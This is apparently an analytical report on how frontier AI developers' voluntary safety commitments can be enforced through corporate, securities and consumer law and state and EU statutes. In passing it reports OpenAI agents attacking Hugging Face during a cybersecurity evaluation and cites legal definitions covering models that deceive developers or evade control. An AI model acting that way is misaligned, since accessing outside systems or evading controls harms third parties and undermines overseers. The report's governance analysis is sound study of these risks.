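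The $2 million alternative does not apply to an unlisted company. OpenAI is reportedly seeking funds at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and 2% of that would be $25 billion. A stock-market listing therefore opens this route to many more investors, including small funds that buy shares to bring a case.

But directors without a conflict of interest would probably win if they had taken advice on the missing audit and concluded that an early release would benefit the public. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if the directors had never considered the public. Even then, the plaintiffs would be more likely to get a court order than damages, because Delaware lets companies shield directors who have no conflict from damages for failing to balance interests.

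The duty helps directors who want to delay a model more than it helps shareholders who want to force a delay. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, draws a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, the directors had to accept even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down, and a developer's directors could likewise defend an expensive audit to angry shareholders.

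### The price of enforcing Anthropic's Trust

Somebody may also need to enforce the duties of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley and colleagues explain that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. No beneficiary can complain to a court if the trustees neglect their work, so the trust agreement has to specify who can.

According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if one investor or a group holds at least 10% of the votes attached to "Non-Trust Voting Shares". They must have held that much continuously for a year and must keep it throughout the litigation. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by trustees. The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

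Buying 10% would cost roughly $130 billion if every outstanding share had one vote and the price did not rise during the purchase. This estimate is based on the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares at the close on 19 November, which was about $1.3 trillion according to The Paypers. The fully diluted figure of $1.8 trillion also includes securities such as stock options, which do not vote yet. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) gives an undiluted valuation of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, so 10% would have cost roughly $110 billion then.

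The true figure is probably lower because Class N shares, held mainly by strategic partners, normally have no vote. If Class N shares made up a quarter of the outstanding shares, for instance, 10% of the votes would cost about $98 billion at the November close.

Even an investor who bought every share in the offering might not qualify. The 980 million shares sold were about 7% of outstanding shares, based on the November figures. They were 5.8% of the equity at the higher valuation in News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). They would carry 10% of the relevant votes only if more than about a quarter of the outstanding shares could not vote. The buyer would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue.

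A group of existing shareholders could reach 10% without buying more shares, and they would still own their shares after the case. Thirteen funds holding $10 billion of shares each would be enough under the $130 billion estimate. But if one of them sold shares during the litigation, the group might fall below the threshold and lose its right to continue.

In the missed-audit scenario, plaintiffs who met the threshold would still have to show that the trustees had failed in their own duties, since the company made the audit promise. The trustees might have done so by ignoring the release when they could have questioned or replaced directors, for example. A court would probably give them considerable freedom to decide how to respond.

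The parties who can most easily sue have little reason to complain about lenient trustees. The Trust is supposed to hold the company and the founders to account, and the trustees would have to sue each other. Large shareholders might prefer an early release. The agreement therefore protects better against trustees who obstruct the company than against trustees who let it do as it likes. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues describe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

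Sharma stresses that these limits apply only to enforcing the Trust, so shareholders keep their other remedies. An investor with $2 million of Anthropic shares could therefore sue the directors over their balancing duty, even though the threshold for enforcing the Trust may be 65,000 times higher.

### False statements to investors

Once a company has sold shares to the public, investors can sue if it misled them. The strictest rules cover the registration documents for an offering. If these misstate a fact that matters to investors, the company can be liable even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. For an ordinary blog post or interview, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also have bought or sold shares and lost money because of the falsehood.

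A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement. In the hypothetical, the company may have sincerely intended in January to have every model audited. Investors would have a stronger case based on a statement from May, if managers had already decided to skip the audit, or on a June launch announcement that still advertised an audit.

Enforcement depends just as much on a commitment's wording. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. Anthropic's filing is more specific in places. Sharma reports that in the filing, the company says that before each model release its Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Investors could test that claim against each release. The company also says in the filing that assessments "may" lead it to delay a model, but investors could not test that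 claim.

Damages could reach billions of dollars. Suppose the hypothetical developer had sold 980 million shares at $83, the terms of Anthropic's offering, and its prospectus falsely stated that an auditor had examined every model. If the shares were worth $70 when investors sued, they could claim up to $13 a share, or $12.7 billion if every share qualified. A buyer who had paid $100 on the market could still claim only the loss from $83, because the law measures losses from no higher than the offer price. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall.

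But the shares might rise after the release, because investors who value speed could welcome the decision to skip the audit. Without a loss, shareholders would have nothing to recover. Securities law therefore works best when a safety failure also hurts the company's business.

### Consumer protection and contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive.

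An audit promise on a sales page for hospitals would be a good basis for such a case, particularly if it was still on the page after June. The same promise in a long policy document that few customers read would be a weaker basis. The developer would argue that customers chose the model for its price and performance and did not care who had audited it.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can obtain an order against repeating it and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches. State authorities can often seek penalties for a first violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a judge treated a million misled subscribers as a million violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion,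 though the judge could set a far smaller penalty.

Regulators can also call a practice unfair even if the company promised nothing. The FTC would have to show that releasing the unaudited model caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. This would be difficult to show if nobody had been hurt yet.

Business customers can avoid some of these problems by putting the audit in their contracts. Sharma advises them to negotiate notice of material changes to promised protections, a right to have problems corrected and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. If the contract omits the audit, the developer would probably cite standard terms stating that the written contract is the entire agreement. A hospital that had negotiated such a clause could refuse the unaudited model or terminate, though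 it would still have to prove a loss to recover damages.

A few large buyers may have the leverage to get these terms, while an individual subscriber can only cancel. A News reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

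Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The details come from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, and plans to seek testimony from both companies' top executives. Investigators would need marketing materials to compare a company's claims with its conduct, but asking for them does not imply that the claims were false.

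CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents. "Enforcement action" is a strong term for an investigation that may end without charges. But the subpoena is still more enforceable than the Accord, because a company can be taken to court for refusing a valid demand for documents.

The inquiry also puts Andrew Ferguson in an unusual position. As chair of the FTC, he has legal powers over the companies, but he also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which gives him a reason to want them to succeed.

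### OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware

OpenAI made some of its most enforceable safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In 2025 it needed them not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained commitments in exchange. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The public usually cannot enforce a safety pledge, but in this case an attorney general can act on its behalf.

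The memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) contains these terms on the Safety and Security Committee and on supervision:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Approval | A contract between the nonprofit and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| Halting releases | The committee keeps the power to require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
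| Changes | The attorney general promptly receives the contract and any material amendments, and gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available quarterly, and members of another nonprofit board committee twice a year |
| Disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves them |
| Ending the agreement | Both sides must consent in writing |

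OpenAI cannot withdraw from the Accord's terms as it could from an ordinary safety policy. A deputy general counsel signed for the nonprofit and stated that they had authority to bind it. California's agreement also depended on the nonprofit board approving the restructuring. The Accord does not name a court.

The approval right appears stronger than the power to reverse decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because a release should have to wait for the committee's approval. But the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the right. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

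There is some evidence that the committee uses its power and is more than a formality. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions. He reported no pushback. His testimony does not establish how long the delays lasted or how serious the problems were.

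If OpenAI had skipped the audit, it would not automatically have broken the memorandum, which does not require audits. California would have a stronger case if management had released the model without an audit the committee had insisted on. California could also object if the directors had dropped the audit to increase profits, because they may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The attorney general could ask the San Francisco court to order compliance, but the memorandum sets no fine.

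California would still have to find out what had happened. The regular meetings help, but they depend on the company reporting its problems candidly. The attorney general can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but this provision covers major transactions such as a change of control, not individual releases.

Both states have started to use their investigative powers. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served one too. A subpoena can force OpenAI to produce evidence, but does not establish that the company broke the 2025 terms.

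### Which routes anyone has used

State authorities have gone furthest in court. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states after the Hugging Face attack, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office then subpoenaed the company to examine whether its safety failures broke state law. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in October.

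California has also sued OpenAI in the San Francisco court named in the memorandum. The Russian trade site Sostav, relaying a MediaPost report in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, describes a claim of unfair business practices. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI put rapid growth ahead of safety and tested powerful models without enough protection. He wants money and an order against the practices, but must still prove the allegations.

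California's suit, as Sostav describes it, challenges OpenAI's conduct during testing and could go ahead even if the company had never made a safety pledge. The same is true of a suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a few days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. The nonprofits want a halt to further AI development because, they argue, the companies cannot adequately control their systems.

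Regulators have experience with false claims about AI products. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. That case concerned what a product could do, but a false claim that an auditor had examined a model is similar enough that the FTC could use the same law.

No court appears to have held a frontier developer liable for breaking a voluntary safety commitment. No board is known to have dismissed an executive for it, and no shareholders are known to have won damages over it. This may be because deception and loss are hard to prove. When Nvidia missed its Seoul deadline for publishing a document, its customers, who were buying chips, would have struggled to show that the missing document had misled them, and shareholders would have struggled to trace a loss to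 it.

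## How binding public law differs

Under general law, anyone who wants to enforce a safety promise usually has to prove that the promise deceived customers or cost investors money. If a safety statute applies, the state only has to show that the company did not do what the law required.

American states built their AI safety statutes on promises that companies had already made. The California Legislature noted in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently enough to protect the public. It therefore made publishing a framework compulsory. New York and Illinois followed with laws that repeat long passages of California's almost word for word.

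### Five points of comparison

A commitment and a statute can contain the same sentence, such as "the developer will publish a safety framework". They differ in who sets the content, who may change it, who can demand information, what happens after a breach, and whether a company can withdraw.

| | Who sets the content | Who may change it | Who can demand information | What a breach costs | Can a company leave? |
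|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | The signers, in outline; each company designs its own controls | The signers | Each company's board committee | Nothing specified | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The state sets the topics; the company writes the framework | The state for the law; the company for its framework | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Only by leaving the market or falling below the thresholds |
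| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, with more detail required | As in California; a state office can also make rules | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus rules for audits | As in California | State emergency agency, attorney general and the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in California |
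| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets standards for auditors | The state | The state, from auditors | No penalty for a developer that skips an audit | Developers need not take part |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act sets duties; the code gives detailed measures | EU legislators for the Act; its drafters and the Commission for the code | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The code, yes; the Act, only by leaving the market |

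Leaving a state's market is hardly practical for a large developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Nor can a company avoid California's law by moving its headquarters to Texas, because nothing in SB 53 limits it to developers based in California, according to the firm's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*.

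The first two columns show a weakness in the state laws. Legislators chose the topics a framework must cover, but the company still writes the framework and can rewrite it.

### Turning a company's promises into duties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

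A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

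The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and internal governance. SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are sufficient, but a company must follow the framework it publishes. The law firm Davis Polk warns clients that the law is more than a disclosure rule because any practice a company describes in its framework creates a compliance risk.

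A promise's legal status can therefore depend on where the company puts it. If a developer writes in its California framework that an outsider will audit every model before release, it has a legal duty to arrange those audits, but the same promise in a blog post creates no such duty under SB 53. This is why it matters that OpenAI chose the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its California document.

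SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, wherever they appear. A developer that skipped the audits could break the law by claiming in a blog post that it had done them. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, it broke only a voluntary commitment, but the same omission today could be illegal if the model were above the threshold.

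California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody is known to have been injured, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report the incident. The Accord's promise that models will not access outside systems in unintended ways is broader than California's definition, but it has no legal force.

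All three laws also have a gap for smaller companies. A developer that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic information, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue would not need a framework and would face no fine under those clauses for hiding an incident.

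### What New York adds

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and they must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it every two years and help pay for the office's work. Filing late can cost $1,000 a day. The office can make rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for new information without a new statute. California's law gives no agency such a general power.

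New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

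A statute can therefore change, but weakening this one required both houses and the governor to agree. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois's law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

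According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which preserves earlier versions of the California bill, one draft also required annual audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. They also replaced a duty to describe testing "in specific detail" with a looser duty to describe an approach.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is officially called, settles several points that the Accord leaves open:

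- **Independence.** Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- **Access.** The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require it to read them on the premises and forbid copying.
- **Findings.** The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.
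- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois will require a company to follow its own framework and an auditor to check whether it does. Mowshowitz considers this check the most important job missing from OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company could follow a weak one perfectly and get a clean report.

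### Verification without an obligation

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent facts or have conflicts of interest.

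The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to hire an auditing organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary. The law does give developers a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit does not decide the case.

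AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813.

The two laws may at first matter more in Illinois than in California. Illinois's audit requirement begins on the day California's criteria are due, and a developer looking for a competent auditor could start with organisations California has approved. But Illinois does not require this, so a developer could choose an auditor that never applied for California's approval.

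### What the laws require of directors

None of these American state laws requires a board to approve a safety framework, create a safety committee or vote on a release. A framework must describe internal governance, but a company could comply by leaving that governance entirely to managers. The Accord is stronger on this point because its signers promised a board committee.

California and Illinois require large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers or violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. A director who ignored the reports would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known about the problem. New York's act has no equivalent requirements.

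Illinois's auditors must also assess whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out its controls and given them enough power. Such an audit could reveal that colleagues routinely overrule the safety chief. But the requirement covers managers, and auditors need not examine whether the directors are independent.

### Europe's voluntary code inside a compulsory law

The European Union has combined a statute with a voluntary commitment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

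The Act does not specify how a company should do all this. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice with comments from developers, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, but those that do not sign have to show compliance in another way.

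This assessment is closer to ratification than Trump's signature on the Accord is, because two public bodies examined a text and approved it, and their approval has a legal effect. Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that reject it still have the underlying duties.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers severe risks. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia was not on the Commission's published list of signatories that August. Two of the Accord's six signers had therefore stayed out of the European code before accepting the vaguer American text.

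The code covers boards in more detail than the American laws do. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the measures work. They can assign oversight to a committee of the management body in its supervisory role, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Management must also provide the necessary staff and money and encourage a culture in which people can raise concerns. The Accord's board committees could fill the oversight role for a European signatory, provided they oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and don't just receive reports.

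Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, giving it false information, or refusing it documents or access to a model. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine the company if it disobeys. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

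The maximum European fines are much larger than the American ones. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or about $5 million an hour, so a $1 million American penalty would equal roughly 12 minutes of revenue. A company with an annual turnover of $33.2 billion could face a European fine of nearly $1 billion.

### Two tests

Suppose again that a large developer promises an independent audit of every model before release, then skips the audit for one model because a competitor is about to launch. In a second case, the developer first rewrites its framework to promise only to "consider" an audit, then releases the model without one. The table assumes each law is fully in force.

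| | Promised audit skipped | Framework rewritten to promise less |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord | No penalty | No penalty |
| SB 53 | A violation if the promise is in the framework | Allowed if the company publishes the change and its reasons |
| RAISE Act | A violation if the promise is in the framework | Allowed on the same terms |
| SB 315 | A violation if the promise is in the framework; skipping the annual audit is always one | Allowed on the same terms, but the annual audit remains compulsory |
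| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No violation | No violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly a violation, depending on what the Act requires for that model | Possibly a violation if the new framework falls below what the Act requires |

The three state laws cover the first case fairly well. The attorney general would not have to show that the promise deceived a customer or that the model harmed anyone. The company's release report would supply some of the evidence, because it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a private citizen could not recover it.

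A developer might not wait six weeks for its auditor just to avoid the fine. The laws cap the penalty for each violation, but do not specify whether three unaudited models count as one violation or three. Even a $3 million fine would be small for a company that expected to lose a large contract by waiting.

Breaking the law could also weaken the directors' defence against a shareholder suit for poor oversight, which may worry a board more than the fine. Directors who knowingly let the company skip an audit promised in its published California framework would have a weaker defence than if the audit were purely voluntary, because skipping the promised audit is illegal.

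In Europe, the code generally requires independent outside evaluation before release, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A competitor's launch does not exempt a company from this requirement. Failing to follow the code does not carry a fine by itself, so the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act to impose one.

All three state laws allow the second case. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The framework must still cover the use of outside assessors, though a promise to consider them "where appropriate" probably meets that requirement.

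It is also unclear whether the 30 days would allow a company to drop the audit on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the published framework until it published a replacement. Davis Polk's description of the duty supports that reading because it refers to practices in the "published framework", but a court would have to decide.

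The state laws do little to stop a developer from weakening its safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks. Even if the promise had been in Anthropic's California framework, the law would have required the company only to publish the new text and explain the change, which it did anyway.

European law offers more protection because a company's duties are not limited to what its own framework says. A signatory must keep its framework in line with the state of the art, record how and why it changed, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. The Commission can object to the content of the new text if it no longer provides for adequate control of systemic risk. But a company can still drop a promise that went beyond the Act, so European law might not have preserved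 Anthropic's pause commitment.

A legislature could close much of the gap without writing detailed technical rules. For example, it could require 60 days' notice before a company weakens its framework, and let the attorney general challenge a change that leaves a known catastrophic risk without a credible safeguard. Companies could still replace a poor test with a better one.

### Enforcement so far

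These laws have little track record yet. New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. California's suit against OpenAI reportedly alleges unfair business practices. That claim does not depend on SB 53, so the suit may not test whether a developer must follow its own framework.

Annual reports required from 1 January 2027 should provide more evidence on SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must summarise reports from employees. Both will publish only anonymised totals, which could show whether developers are reporting incidents but probably not which developer did what.

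The Commission had held the power to fine for only four months by early December 2026. It must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it imposes a fine, so a contested case would probably take more than four months.

### Congress and the federal override of state laws

On 29 September 2026, the day the Accord was signed, one senator's objection reportedly stopped a bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. This suggests that the bill's supporters had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it later, but the only national text agreed that day was voluntary.

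The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress in late October, shares many principles with both the state laws and the Accord, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois could keep its stricter audit rules if the Act set a national minimum, but developers would have fewer duties if it replaced state law altogether and required less than Illinois does.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them before Congress has passed a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to prepare a federal law that would override them.

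The order did not repeal any state law, which the president has no power to do. It also did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which enacted its law the following July. A lawsuit could still block a state law, for instance if a judge found that it unlawfully regulates interstate commerce or forces companies to speak.

The state laws already leave room for federal rules. California can accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can do the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits. The Accord would not qualify because it sets no requirements for reporting incidents. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so federal agencies could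 limit the law's effect through their contracts without a vote in Congress.

### The argument over codification

The best argument for codification is that it covers companies that would not volunteer. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, but they must comply with the state laws if they train large enough models. A careful developer also has less to fear from a careless competitor if an attorney general can sue either.

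Tony Rost's comparison of six ways to govern AI gives this argument some support. Rost considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six, even though they are the main arrangement for governing the most capable systems. He does not settle on a reason, because his six cases cannot show whether powerful AI is inherently hard to govern or companies designed weak rules for themselves. If the second explanation is right, better laws could help a good deal.

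Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write good rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Anthropic's experience makes the danger of acting too early believable, because its best safety tests changed too quickly for its board to approve them in advance. A statute that named a particular test in 2024 would probably be out of date by now.

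The American laws largely avoid this problem. They let a company choose its method but require it to explain and follow that method. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. The objection would be stronger against a law that prescribed technical safeguards in detail.

A better argument for voluntary commitments is that companies may promise less once they can be fined for breaking their promises. A developer's lawyers would prefer "may" to "will" in a document that an attorney general can enforce, and xAI had already replaced "would" with "may" in many places in its framework before SB 53 became law. Voluntary texts can also be more ambitious. The Accord includes board committees, and Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. No American state law requires either.

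Some loss of ambition in companies' commitments may be worth accepting, because a promise that a company would delete once it became enforceable offers the public little protection. Still, a frank description of a company's plans can help outsiders judge the company. The risk of losing ambition is greatest when the law requires a company to follow its framework but sets almost no minimum for what the framework must contain. A higher minimum would make vague wording less useful, and companies could keep their more experimental goals in a separate document.

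Companies also complain about different rules in each state. The differences among these three laws are manageable because their definitions and lists of topics are nearly the same. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time before the audit rule applies to plan how to combine their compliance programmes for all three states. A developer could write one detailed framework and report every incident within 72 hours. The complaint would be more serious if thirty more states passed laws with different definitions, and a strong federal statute would then be the better solution.

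The clearest advantage of voluntary action is speed. The Accord's signers agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois's requirement begins. If they meet that date, they will protect people sooner than the law could, and Illinois's attorney general will have working audits to compare with those of slower companies. If they miss it, no state can compel an audit until 2028.
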